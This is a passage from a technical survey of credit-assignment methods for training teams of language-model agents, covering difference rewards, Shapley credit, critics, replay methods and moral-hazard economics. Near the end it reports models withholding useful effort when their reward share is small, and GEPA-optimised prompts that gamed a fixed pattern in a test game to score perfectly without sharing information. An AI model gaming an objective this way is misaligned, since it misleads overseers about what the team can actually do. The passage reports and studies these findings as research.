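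| Credit rule | Worst equilibrium, guaranteed | Best equilibrium, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley, at most 2 agents per item | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley, at most 10 agents per item | 10/19 | 10/19 |
| Rule with the best worst case, many agents per item | about 0.63 | about 0.63 |

Under the difference reward, the best arrangement is always an equilibrium, though the team may not find it. Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that if a rule of this kind guarantees more than half of the best achievable value in the worst case, the best arrangement is no longer always an equilibrium. They avoided this trade-off only by telling agents more about the rest of the system, roughly the value of the best item that nobody had picked. These guarantees apply to the outcomes where agents can settle if each keeps choosing its best reply, and noisy training of language models may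 not settle at one of them.

The misalignment arises because Shapley credit also scores smaller teams. The second reviewer's credit for a duplicate login check comes entirely from the order in which it arrives first and is scored as if its partner weren't there. Ben-Gal and Tong's retention method keeps the partner in the team, which gives Shapley credit the right average update, although it may still misrank actions in a particular run. Because this update moves each agent in the same direction as the shared reward on average, it loses the push that freed the two reviewers.

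### Cost and approximation

An exact calculation needs the score of every possible group of agents. That is 2ⁿ scores for n agents, or 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. Difference rewards need only the team's score and one more score per agent. With language models, each extra score usually means running part of the task again.

The standard shortcut is to sample some of the orders. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes computing exact values for small teams and sampling orders for larger ones, then using the results to train a model that predicts which agents are worth calling on a new task. If the scores are fixed, the credits from each sampled order still sum to the team's score, and an agent that never changes the score still gets zero. But interchangeable agents get equal credit only on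 average. In the three-agent example, a single sampled order gives all the credit to one agent. A learned prediction needn't keep any of these properties.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a method for scoring a group of language models but present no experiments. The method replays the original run up to the first turn of a removed agent. From then on, the remaining agents write new messages, and a fixed substitute replaces each message from a removed agent. In the example of two reviewers and one bug, Shapley credit gives the duplicate half of the result, which contradicts the paper's claim that duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing.

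SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), is named after the Shapley value but uses a simpler calculation. One language model acts as both a planner, which splits a question into subtasks, and several workers, which search for answers. Each worker's credit is a difference reward, which SHARP calculates by masking the worker out of the finished run and subtracting the resulting accuracy (0 or 1) from the original accuracy. The planner's credit is a constant times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. SHARP adds these credits to a shared reward for a correct answer and a reward for valid tool calls.

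The difference from true Shapley credit matters when workers' contributions overlap. If two workers each find the fact that the planner needs, neither they nor the planner get any credit, whereas the Shapley values would be 2/3 for the planner and 1/6 for each worker. The planner gets more credit for a plan in which every worker is essential than for an equally successful plan with a backup. In the run with the backup, the agents learn only from the shared reward and the tool reward.

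SHARP averaged 32.56 across four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the strongest baseline, MATPO, which trains on a shared reward. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, MuSiQue, where accuracy rose from 47.00 to 50.76. Crediting only the planner gave 47.60 on MuSiQue, and crediting only the workers gave 48.00. By SHARP's own credit measure, the share of worker calls that made the answer worse fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. These results support adding individual credit to a shared reward, but they don't show that Shapley values would do better than difference rewards, because SHARP never computes Shapley values.

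Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, though their "team" is a set of answers that one model samples for the same question. Their method, GCPO, gives a set a high value if it contains many correct answers reached by different reasoning. If m correct answers are identical, their joint value is log(1 + ηm), where η is a constant, so each further copy adds less. The usual difference reward, which they call leave-one-out, gives each copy little credit because removing one barely lowers the joint value while the others remain. Shapley credit divides the joint value equally among the copies.

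When η = 1 and there are four identical correct answers and one entirely different correct answer, leave-one-out gives each copy 0.22, Shapley gives each copy 0.40, and both give the different answer 0.69. GCPO then rescales the Shapley credits to sum to the number of correct answers, so each copy gets 0.87 and the different answer gets 1.51. The rescaled credits are no longer Shapley values. If the different answer had been wrong, each copy would have received 1, although its Shapley value would still have been 0.40.

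When Chen, Liang and colleagues replaced Shapley credit with leave-one-out, single-answer accuracy fell from 49.02 to 48.23 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct fell from 66.47 to 64.05 per cent. Shapley credit's benefit is small, but it adds little time in this setting because GCPO computes the value of every subset from answers it already has. A training step took 320.6 seconds, compared with 316.9 for the standard method. In a team made up of a planner, coder and reviewer, the agents would have to run again for most of the subsets.

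Credits used for training may not need to sum to the team's score. That property matters when dividing a payment, but adding a constant to an agent's credit changes the sum without changing the agent's average update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in simulated games where agents had to work with unfamiliar teammates. They built the Shapley properties into the training of each agent's estimated value instead of scoring every group. A version without the requirement that the values sum to the team's value performed better in some settings.

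## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

The worked examples so far assumed their counterfactual scores, such as the 70 that the team would have reached without a plan. In training, a designer needs such a score for every agent in every batch. One way to get it is to run the alternative and record its score. This takes computing time and leaves random noise, which more runs reduce. The other way is to train a model to predict the score. Each prediction takes little computing time, but if the model is wrong about an action, querying it again returns the same wrong number.

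### Replaying one step in a simulator

If the agents work inside a simulator, the designer can restore an earlier moment and change one action. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator of this kind. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a map of 64 by 64 cells. At each step, each agent picks one of 20 combinations of a move and a way of fighting the fire. All eight share one reward, the negative of the burning added in that step. Calculating one agent's difference reward takes four steps:

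1. Save the simulator's state, including the agents' positions and water, and the random draw that decides where the fire spreads next.
2. Advance the fire by one step with every agent's firefighting in place.
3. Restore the saved state, delete what this one agent did to the fire, and advance again with the same random draw.
4. Credit the agent with the difference in burning.

The method needs one extra simulated step per agent, so eight for every real step. Reusing the random draw makes the result precise. With separate draws, the fire might jump a road in one run and not in the other, and the agent would get the credit or the blame. On 32 saved moments, under an earlier version of the rules, separate draws made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. They also made 47 per cent of the credits negative, although firefighting in this simulator can never add to the burning.

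The remaining error comes from looking only one step ahead. A crew that clears a strip of ground gets no credit at that step if the fire doesn't reach the strip until ten steps later. Credits at later steps don't make up for this, because by then the strip exists in both of the runs being compared. A move towards the fire does get some credit, because the learning algorithm adds an agent's later rewards to the value of its earlier actions.

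### Learning the counterfactual with a critic

Many systems can't be restored to an earlier moment, and extra simulation is expensive even where they can. COMA, published in 2018, replaced the extra runs with a critic, a model that learns to predict the team's future reward. In the form that Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give for it, the credit is

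credit of agent i = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σₓ πᵢ(x) Q(s, x, a₋ᵢ)

Here s is the state of the world and Q is the critic's prediction. This is the average-action credit with predictions in place of scores. The procedure is:

1. Run the team, and record the states, the actions and the rewards.
2. Train Q to predict, from the state and all the agents' actions, the reward that the team went on to collect.
3. For one agent, query Q for each action the agent could have taken, with the teammates' actions fixed.
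4. Average these predictions, weighted by the agent's policy, and subtract the average from the prediction for the action it took.

COMA needs no extra runs or reward calls, but the designer has to train a second network, the critic, alongside the agents. A critic with a fixed number of inputs also needs placeholders for agents that drop out partway through a run. Cohen and colleagues found that a simple network learned more slowly with more placeholders, and they built a version of COMA whose critic accepts any number of agents.

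The larger problem is that the training data contain the result of only one action per agent at each moment. Moghaddasi proves that fitting a fully flexible model to these results leaves the values of all the other actions undetermined, so the credit is undetermined too. A real network estimates these values by generalising from other moments, and its estimates may be poor.

A critic can also predict the team's reward well but assign credit poorly. Suppose the team's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, mostly because some requests are harder than others, while the choice of plan changes the score by a point or two. A critic that explains 95 per cent of the variance has a typical error of 4.5 points, larger than the plan's effect. Some of that error cancels in the subtraction, but a good overall fit does not guarantee that enough of it will cancel.

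### Replayed and learned credit on the same fires

Moghaddasi tested both estimators with MAPPO, a multi-agent policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change a policy. A third group learned from the shared reward, and a fourth from a local reward that counts the cells an agent treats on or next to the fire. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. Each figure below averages the middle half of eight training runs, tested on thirty new fires. In the last column, ground crews had to carry their water and could start a cleared strip from burned ground.

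| Credit | Burn score, standard rules | Burn score, changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Replayed difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Learned credit (COMA-style critic) | 27.0% | – |

The replayed difference reward beat each alternative in all eight pairs of runs with matched random seeds. Under the standard rules, the local reward achieved about a third of the difference reward's gain. The local reward credits two crews for treating the same cell and credits work near the fire that saves nothing, while the difference reward does neither.

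Agents trained on learned credit did no better than agents trained on the shared reward. Half of the learned-credit agents stopped learning because their action scores passed a limit in the training code, after which updates had no effect. The limit doesn't explain the result, because without it most of the agents kept learning and still scored 27.3 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for agents trained alongside them on the shared reward. Training the critic on replayed one-step outcomes of the actions not taken gave 26.9 per cent.

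Moghaddasi then checked four critics whose agents had not got stuck. From saved moments, the simulator played each of an agent's 20 actions through to the end of the fire 16 times, with the same random draws for every action. The critics explained 91 to 95 per cent of the variance in the team's return, but the credits they assigned to individual actions were 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments in the fires, with 64 replays per action, the credits were 20 to 42 times too large. Noise inflates the replayed credits, so the true ratios are probably higher.

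The size alone would do little harm, since MAPPO rescales the credits in each batch. Each critic also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which is more worrying because these have different tools. Untrained critics did the same. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases tested for each critic, all 20 actions led to the same result in every replay, but the critic scored some higher than others.

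Replay also has limits. For one critic, even 256 replays per action were too few to determine the correct order of an agent's actions, so the study can't show how often the critics ranked them wrongly. The training comparison changed both the source of the counterfactual and the time span. Replayed credit covered a single step, where noise is low, while the critic had to estimate an action's effect on the rest of the fire.

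### Re-running the team from a changed message

A team that communicates only in text is easier to restore than a fire, because the text written so far can contain everything the next agent needs. C3, the method of Chen and colleagues in *The Trace Is the State*, uses this to value individual messages, and is the one method of that kind in Zhang's collection. For the planner, coder and reviewer, it works as follows:

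1. Freeze the three models, run the team once, and record everything that each agent reads and writes.
2. Return to the planner's turn and have the planner write four alternative plans for the same request.
3. After each plan, let the coder and the reviewer finish the job four times, and average the four scores. Each of these completions is a continuation.
4. Credit each plan with its average score minus the mean of the other three plans' averages.
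5. Do the same at the coder's turn, with the recorded plan fixed, and at the reviewer's turn, with the plan and the program fixed. Then update the models.

The baseline in step 4 leaves out the message under judgment:

credit of message j = Q̂ⱼ − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{k≠j} Q̂ₖ

Here Q̂ⱼ is the average score after message j, and n is the number of alternatives. If the four plans average 80, 70, 60 and 50, their credits are 20, 6.7, −6.7 and −20. If some messages get more continuations than others, C3 gives their averages more weight in the baseline. The credit is correct on average for the same target as the sequential aristocrat utility, and it uses no learned model. Every alternative is a message the agent might have written, so C3 also avoids the shift in later agents' input that deleting a message causes.

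With three decisions, four alternatives per decision and four continuations per alternative, one request needs 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 scored runs. Few of these are complete runs, because a new plan requires two further messages, a new program one, and a new review none. The 48 runs therefore need 60 messages, including the 12 alternatives, compared with 144 for 48 complete runs. If the tests always give the same program the same score, repeating them after a review adds nothing, so 36 runs are enough. With the same settings, a chain of ten agents needs 160 scored runs and 760 messages, since the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the chain's length.

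Chen and colleagues trained a team of two, in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor solves the problem. For each problem, the Reasoner wrote two plans and the Actor wrote four solutions for each plan. Training used the eight scores both to value the plans and to compare the solutions. This took 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate runs.

#### How noisy the credit is

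For a given set of alternatives, the variance of a message's credit is

σ² n² / (B(n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the score when the same message is continued repeatedly, and B is the total number of continuations at that decision. With four alternatives and four continuations each, this is σ²/3. If the score after one plan has a standard deviation of 20 points, the noise in the plan's credit has a standard deviation of about 11.5. Halving it takes four times as many continuations. In six team layouts with two to ten decisions, the measured variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times what the formula gives.

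C3 is less suited to large teams than the formula suggests. The formula has no term for the number of agents, but noise matters only relative to the real differences between messages, which can be very small. Chen and colleagues measured the noise and these differences for the first message of each layout, on maths problems scored 0 or 1. They also split the continuations in half and checked how well the two halves' rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column below follows from their variances.

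| Layout | Variance of messages' true values | Noise variance, four continuations | Agreement between halves | Continuations per message for noise to equal the real differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 | about 1 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 | about 2 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 | about 5 |
| Three agents | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 | about 11 |
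| Five agents | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 | about 15 |
| Ten agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 | about 65 |

In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, and its wording hardly affects the final answer, so ranking its messages using four continuations is no better than chance. Chain length doesn't fully explain this, since two agents taking two turns each did much better than three agents taking one each. A designer can run the split-half check on a sample of requests and use continuations only for decisions where the rankings repeat.

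#### Tests against a reference and in training

To check C3's accuracy, Chen and colleagues ran 16 fresh continuations for each alternative in the two-agent team and used the averages as a reference. C3's ranking from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference. A second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest correlation the reference allowed. A critic trained on C3-style runs from 400 other decisions reached 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap. However, the critic could rank a new decision without the 16 runs that C3 needed. The critic was a small text model, and a larger one might have done better.

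In training, C3 beat the shared-signal method MAGRPO by 8.28 percentage points on the MATH500 benchmark (82.8 against 74.5 per cent, over five training runs each). MAPPO with a critic scored 69.3 per cent. C3's differences from MAGRPO on three other maths benchmarks were too small or too uncertain to be meaningful.

The size of the MATH500 gain probably depends on the limit of 512 tokens (pieces of words) per message. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already scored 88.5, more than any trained team scored under the shorter limit. Under the longer limit, C3 scored 89.5, MAPPO 88.9 and MAGRPO 89.0, with one trained model per method. MAGRPO's score is from before its training collapsed, and its final model scored 1.9. Much of the 8.28-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens rather than from better teamwork.

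At the longer limit, C3 used 120.0 million training tokens, 37 per cent fewer than MAPPO's 191.9 million. Writing 10 messages per problem instead of 16 would account for nearly all of that difference.

#### What the record must contain

C3's credit is correct on average only if the record contains everything that affects the later agents, apart from random events that can be drawn again. The record must therefore include the results of tool calls, the contents of any memory and the choice of which agent acts next. If the coder saves a file to a shared server during the first continuation, resetting the text doesn't remove the file, so the second continuation starts from a different state. Chen and colleagues advise treating any system as unsafe to reset this way until someone shows that its record is complete. Their own teams met the condition automatically, because every agent read only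 the problem, the earlier messages and a fixed prompt.

If another language model scores the result in place of a fixed check, the inconsistency in its scores adds to σ², so the designer needs more continuations for the same precision.

### Fitting the score and simulating the rest

C3 has to score every continuation. That is cheap when the score comes from a few tests, but not when a person must rate each program. COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, scores only the original runs and predicts the rest:

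1. Run the team several times on the same request, and score each run once.
2. Fit a model in which each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the team's score. The fit is a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small when data are scarce.
3. For each agent in each run, keep the earlier messages and the agent's own message, and have the later agents write several new continuations.
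4. Do this again with the agent's message redrawn as well.
5. Predict the score of every continuation with the fitted model. The credit is the average prediction from step 3 minus the average from step 4.
6. Update the agents in the order in which they act.

The last step lets COSAC use one batch for the whole team. When an agent updates, every later agent still has the policy that produced the batch, so the simulated continuations remain valid.

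Suppose the fitted model adds 12 points for a detailed plan and 4 for a brief one, and the planner writes each kind half the time. A detailed plan is then worth 4 points more than the planner's average of 8. Suppose also the coder tests its program in 80 per cent of runs after a detailed plan and 40 per cent after a brief one, and the model adds 10 points for testing. A detailed plan raises the coder's expected contribution from its average of 6 points to 8. The credit for the detailed plan is 4 + 2 = 6 points.

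Language-model messages rarely repeat exactly, so the regression has to treat similar ones as the same action. In their coding experiment, Deshmukh and colleagues used a small text model to sort each agent's messages into four to eight groups by similarity. Two plans in the same group get the same fitted amount, even if one contains a fatal mistake, and their credits can differ only because of what the later agents write. Each round of training scored only 12 runs but simulated 192 continuations, four for each of the four agents in each run.

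#### What an additive model misses

COSAC's error comes mainly from the fitted model, and more continuations don't reduce it. COSAC also lacks the tolerance for a bad baseline described earlier, because it uses predictions for both sides of the subtraction. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the error in an agent's credit is small if the model's mistakes hardly vary with the agent's action and the action hardly changes what later agents do. If the model fits the true average score exactly, the error disappears.

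An additive model can't represent a score in which the value of one action depends on another. For example, the two agents choosing a file format score 80 if both pick JSON, 60 if both pick CSV and 0 if they differ. Suppose the second agent sees the first one's choice, but both still choose at random. The best additive model predicts 45 for two JSONs, 25 for two CSVs and 35 for a mismatch. After the first agent picks CSV, the average score over the second agent's two choices is 30, so its correct credit for also picking CSV is 60 − 30 = 30. The additive model gives it 25 − 30 = −5, so training pushes the second agent towards a mismatch.

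Deshmukh and colleagues tested a similar game with four actions per agent. The team gains a point when both choices are odd or both are even, and loses one otherwise. The additive version of COSAC had an average regret of 0.144, worse than MAGRPO's 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of actions cut COSAC's regret to 0.084, with no extra reward calls. When the true score was additive, though, the same terms raised its regret from 0.160 to 0.183, still below MAGRPO's 0.215.

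The number of pair terms grows quickly. Four agents with eight groups of messages each have 32 individual terms and 384 pair terms. The coding experiment ran each task for 30 rounds of 12 runs, so it could have had to fit 416 coefficients from 360 scores per task. Ridge regression would still give an answer, but that answer would depend heavily on the penalty on large coefficients.

#### COSAC's results

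On Deshmukh and colleagues' artificial tasks, with sixteen agents and additive scores, COSAC's squared error was about half that of their version of C3. COSAC also had lower error with four agents (0.92 against 1.76) when interactions mattered as much as individual actions, even though its additive model was wrong in that case. When few runs are scored, a small bias can add less error than high variance does.

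In the learning comparison, every method received the same number of reward calls. With ten agents, COSAC's regret averaged 0.102 over a range of interaction strengths, 18 per cent lower than MAGRPO's 0.125. C3 scored 0.273, and HA-GRPO, which reweights old runs to account for updates already made to earlier agents, scored 0.253. With two agents, MAGRPO did best, at 0.116 against COSAC's 0.125. C3 did badly partly because its continuations used up reward calls, leaving it with fewer updates. The comparison is fair when reward calls use most of the resources, but it provides little evidence about teams whose reward calls use almost none.

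In the first language-model experiment, teams of four small models trained on ten science questions, with one question per training run. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the right answer, the average reward during training, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.721 for COSAC, 0.663 for MAGRPO and 0.564 for C3. When the reward was the share of agents with the right answer, COSAC had a smaller lead during training and MAGRPO finished slightly ahead, though the final difference (0.922 against 0.903) was within the margin of error.

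The second experiment is closer to the running example. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on ten short programming tasks, with three training runs per task. COSAC averaged 0.948 during training and MAGRPO 0.867, so COSAC's shortfall from 1 was 61 per cent smaller. But one task, converting degrees to radians, produced 81 per cent of the gain. Without that task, the shortfall was 24 per cent smaller, and COSAC scored higher than MAGRPO on three of the other nine tasks, the same on two and lower on four.

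The two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 pairs of runs, so COSAC mostly sped up learning without improving the final team. Both experiments measured reward only on the training tasks, so they did not test how the teams would do on new ones.

### Choosing an estimator

None of these studies compares all four estimators on one task, so any rule for choosing among them has to combine separate results. The choice depends mainly on whether the world can be reset, how much time or compute a reward call takes, and how many agents there are.

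If the designer can reset the world and reward calls take little time and compute, running the counterfactual is the safest option. This means replaying with the same random draws in a simulator, or using C3 in a text-only team with a complete record. The planner, coder and reviewer fit this case as long as their tests take seconds and each run starts in a clean copy of the file system. In a longer chain, the designer should use the split-half check to find the decisions worth crediting, because the compute C3 needs rises quickly and many messages may make no measurable difference.

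If the number of reward calls must be kept low, COSAC is the better choice for teams of about four or more agents. It still needs the later agents to respond to simulated messages, so it suits teams whose agents read text rather than the changing state of an outside system. Where agents depend on each other's choices, the model needs terms for pairs of agents, and the designer should check its predictions against scored runs left out of the fit. A few real continuations can show whether the credits at least have the right sign.

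If the world can't be reset and later agents depend on how the world responds, a critic may be the only way to estimate a counterfactual. Even if the critic predicts the team's return well, the wildfire results suggest keeping the shared reward unless a direct comparison shows that the critic's credit produces a better team.

For two or three agents, the shared reward minus its average over several runs is a sensible starting point. It did best with two agents in Deshmukh and colleagues' artificial tasks, and no other signal clearly beat the shared reward with three agents in Ben-Gal and Tong's experiment. The main evidence against it is C3's 8.28-point gain with two agents, which shrank to about half a point when the agents were allowed longer answers.

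## Whether agent-specific rewards reduce free-riding

An agent may contribute little for three reasons, and changing its reward doesn't help with all of them. First, it may receive only a fraction of the team's reward while bearing the full penalty for its own effort. Second, it may receive the full team reward, but its teammates' behavior may make that reward vary so much that the agent learns the penalty for effort long before it learns the benefit. Third, its effort may add nothing, as when a reviewer catches only bugs that another reviewer has already caught. In that case, a reward that made the agent work would waste computing time.

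An agent that does little is not necessarily free-riding, because the work it skipped may not have helped the team enough to be worth doing. To show that a new reward reduces free-riding, an experiment must compare what individual agents do under the old and new rewards, and measure how much work was worth doing. Higher team accuracy is weaker evidence, because training can also raise it by improving the agents that were already doing the work.

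### Ten agents who split their output

The standard account of free-riding comes from economics. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed teams whose members choose their own efforts and share the output. Suppose ten agents each choose an effort e, the output is the sum of their efforts, and effort costs each agent e²/2. Each agent adds e − e²/2 to the team's net result, and this contribution is highest at e = 1. If all ten choose 1, the output is 10 and the total cost is 5, so the net result is 5.

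If the agents split the output equally, agent i receives

(e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀)/10 − eᵢ²/2

An extra unit of effort now earns the agent only a tenth of a unit, so its best choice is 0.1. When all ten choose this, output falls to 1 and the net result to 0.95. Each agent gets 0.095 instead of the 0.5 it would get if all chose 1. But no agent can fix this alone. If the other nine choose 1, an agent that drops from 1 to 0.1 raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.905.

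Unequal shares don't solve the problem. An agent with a share s of the output chooses effort s, so efficient effort from all ten would require every share to be 1, but the shares can only add up to 1. More complicated rules have the same limit. In Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, pay can depend only on total output, because nobody observes individual efforts, and total pay must equal output. For all ten agents to choose efficient effort, each one's pay would have to rise by 1 when output rises by 1, but then total pay would rise by 10.

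Holmstrom's remedy is to have someone outside the team run a pay scheme that doesn't balance the budget. Study notes titled *Holmstrom (1999)* set out one such scheme for ten agents. Each agent gets a tenth of the output if it reaches 10, and loses one unit of pay for every unit by which output falls short. An agent that cuts its effort from 1 to 0.1 lowers output to 9.1 and its own pay from 1 to 0.1, so slacking no longer benefits it. The ten agents are then paid 1 in total, and the outsider keeps the other 8.1.

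Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that unbalanced contracts of this kind produce efficient effort when agents are risk-neutral, but not generally when they dislike risk. This matters less in training because a basic policy-gradient learner maximises its average reward and is therefore risk-neutral.

### Why training rewards don't have to balance

A training program can give each of the ten agents the full output as its reward. Each agent then maximises the output minus e²/2, where e is its own effort, and chooses the efficient effort of 1. The rewards add up to 100 for an output of 10. An employer who paid this much would go bankrupt, but a training program only has to assign the same number to each agent.

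The difference reward also leads to an effort of 1. Removing agent i's effort lowers the output by eᵢ, so the agent's credit is eᵢ and it maximises eᵢ − eᵢ²/2. In this example the credits add up to exactly the output, so even an employer could afford to pay them. But the employer can't calculate the credits without knowing what each agent contributed. A designer who can rerun the team or inspect each agent's messages can find this out.

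In the early 1970s, the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed closely related payments to encourage people to report honestly how much a public project, such as a bridge, is worth to them. A Groves payment gives each person the total value that everyone else gets from the decision, plus an amount that the person's own report can't affect. Together with the value the person gets directly, this makes the person's payoff equal to the value for the whole group plus a constant, so reporting honestly is their best choice. Clarke's version sets the constant to minus the value that the others would have got if they had decided without that person, which makes the payoff equal to the person's effect on the group's total value.

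The full shared reward corresponds to a Groves payment with a constant of zero, and the difference reward corresponds to Clarke's version. Clarke and Groves dealt with hidden information and Holmstrom with hidden effort, but the incentive works the same way because each agent's payoff is the whole result minus something it can't affect. Such payments also generally don't balance the budget, which is a serious obstacle for a town funding a bridge but not for a training program.

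Giving each agent the full shared reward doesn't cause the free-riding that Holmstrom described, and the difference reward can't improve on the incentives this creates. Free-riding returns if a designer divides the team's score among the agents but subtracts the full penalty for each agent's work from its share. In the earlier example of two reviewers, a second careful review added 0.1 to the score and carried a length penalty of 0.05, so a reviewer who received the full score gained 0.05 overall. If the designer split the score three ways among a coder and two reviewers, the reviewer would receive only 0.033 for that review, less than the penalty, and would have no incentive to do it. Dividing the penalty by three as well would restore the incentive.

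Shapley credit can also lead to free-riding, because the agents' shares always add up to the team's score. Suppose a program is worth 0.9 only if the planner, coder and reviewer are all careful. Being careful takes effort equivalent to 0.1 each for the planner and coder and 0.35 for the reviewer. The total effort is 0.55, so the team benefits when all three are careful. The usual Shapley value, calculated by removing agents from the team, gives each agent 0.3. This is less than the reviewer's effort of 0.35, so the reviewer has no incentive to be careful. The difference reward of 0.9 is large enough to provide one.

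### When the cost is clear and the benefit is noisy

Even when careful work raises an agent's expected reward, the agent has to discover this from its training runs, where the effect of a length penalty is easier to detect than the benefit of care. Suppose careful reviewing raises the team's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, and the reviewer is careful in half of its runs. Under the shared reward, it takes about 390 runs for the 10-point gap to reach twice its standard error. A counterfactual reward compares each run with what would have happened if the reviewer had approved the same program without reading it. The credit is 1 in the 10 per cent of careful runs where the review turns a failure into a success, and 0 otherwise, so the same precision takes about 70 runs. As the reviewer becomes less careful, it also collects less evidence about what care achieves, so a policy that drifts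 towards idleness early in training may take a long time to recover.

Difference rewards should help most with this kind of free-riding. The variance results described earlier support this argument, but faster learning on a benchmark doesn't show that an idle agent started contributing.

### Language models that are told their share

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned Holmstrom's problem into a text game and measured each agent's actions. In the two-agent version, each agent must choose an option in its own case. The options have visible values, but one is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either answer a local question worth 0.35, or give up that reward and incur a query cost k to check its partner's options. After checking, it can post a warning on a shared board. The team succeeds if both agents choose their highest-valued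 safe option.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the tested model queried and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the tested model received a share α. Querying gained it α and cost it 0.35 + k, so a model that maximises its own payoff should query when

α > 0.35 + k

For example, with an even split and a query penalty of 0.20, the model would gain 0.50 and lose 0.55 by querying. It should therefore keep the local reward, even though the query is worth 1 to the team.

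Malenfant tested five models at nine query costs, with 3,015 decisions per model. The switch between answering locally and querying came close to the predicted share in three models. For each model, the table gives the average distance between the predicted share and the share at which the model queried half the time. It then gives how often the model queried when the reward for querying was 0.05 below, equal to, or 0.05 above the reward for answering locally.

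| Model | Average distance from prediction | Queries, 0.05 less | Queries, equal payoff | Queries, 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 queried more than half the time throughout, so they have no threshold to compare with the predicted one. Fable queried in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where doing so lowered its own reward. Opus did the same in 46.3 per cent of such decisions, so its small distance from the predicted threshold makes it look more selfish than it was. All five models could identify the higher-reward action at least 99.7 per cent of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain these choices. Some of their written explanations described accepting the loss to keep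 the partner from making an unsafe choice.

This is direct evidence that some language models withhold useful effort when their share is too small and resume it when the share rises. However, the models read their payoffs in the prompt and were not trained on them. A reinforcement learning agent need not see its reward, because the reward acts by changing the agent's parameters. How much a model contributes may also depend on the setting. In the full game, where both agents acted freely, Fable queried only 5.6 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any cost level.

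Lack of skill can look like free-riding too. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, queried in 77.8 per cent of its opportunities in the full game, but useful information reached its partner in only 9.2 per cent. SmolLM3-3B, another small model, hardly queried at first. Malenfant then trained it, without counterfactual credit, to imitate scripted examples of the whole procedure. Information transfer rose from 3.7 to 68.3 per cent and team success from 0.9 to 64.7 per cent.

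### More success with fewer queries

Malenfant also optimised the models' prompts with GEPA, a method in which a model reads records of its own runs and their scores and proposes better instructions. The goal was to maximise the average score across the agents. With Muse Spark, team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while queries fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent of opportunities. Part of the improvement probably came from better formatting, since only 44.4 per cent of Muse Spark's original outputs followed the required format.

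The agents stopped querying because they no longer needed to. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and all three prompts that GEPA produced for Muse included an instruction to avoid that option and pick the next one. A team that does this and answers its local questions correctly scores 1.0, while a team that queries and succeeds scores 0.55.

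To see whether the prompts had come to depend on this pattern, Malenfant kept them fixed and changed which options were unsafe. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, Muse's team success fell to 12.5 per cent. When the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one, it fell to 0. Muse with its original prompt scored 89.1 and 100 per cent on these versions, so both were solvable. (The second is easy without any queries, because the highest-valued option is always safe.)

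Team success in the standard game couldn't have revealed the difference on its own. GEPA also produced three prompts for Opus, all with 100 per cent success in that game. With one, Opus queried at every opportunity and reached 100 per cent in both changed versions too. With the other two, Opus almost never queried, and success fell to 12.5 per cent in the first changed version and 0 per cent in the second, as it did with Muse's prompts.

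#### Rewarding queries that make a difference

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), still uses GEPA to propose new prompts but changes how it judges them:

1. Create four versions of each training case that look identical but have different unsafe options, so that no rule based on visible values can solve all of them.
2. For each version and each agent, replay the game once with a query and once for each valid local answer.
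3. Subtract the best score without the query from the score with it. This counts the query cost and the lost local reward as well as any effect on the partner's choice.
4. Credit the agent with the smallest of the four differences. The credit is zero if that difference is negative, or if the agent failed to query in any of the four versions.
5. Prefer prompts that combine a high credit with a high score in the worst of the four versions, once they meet basic requirements such as correct formatting.

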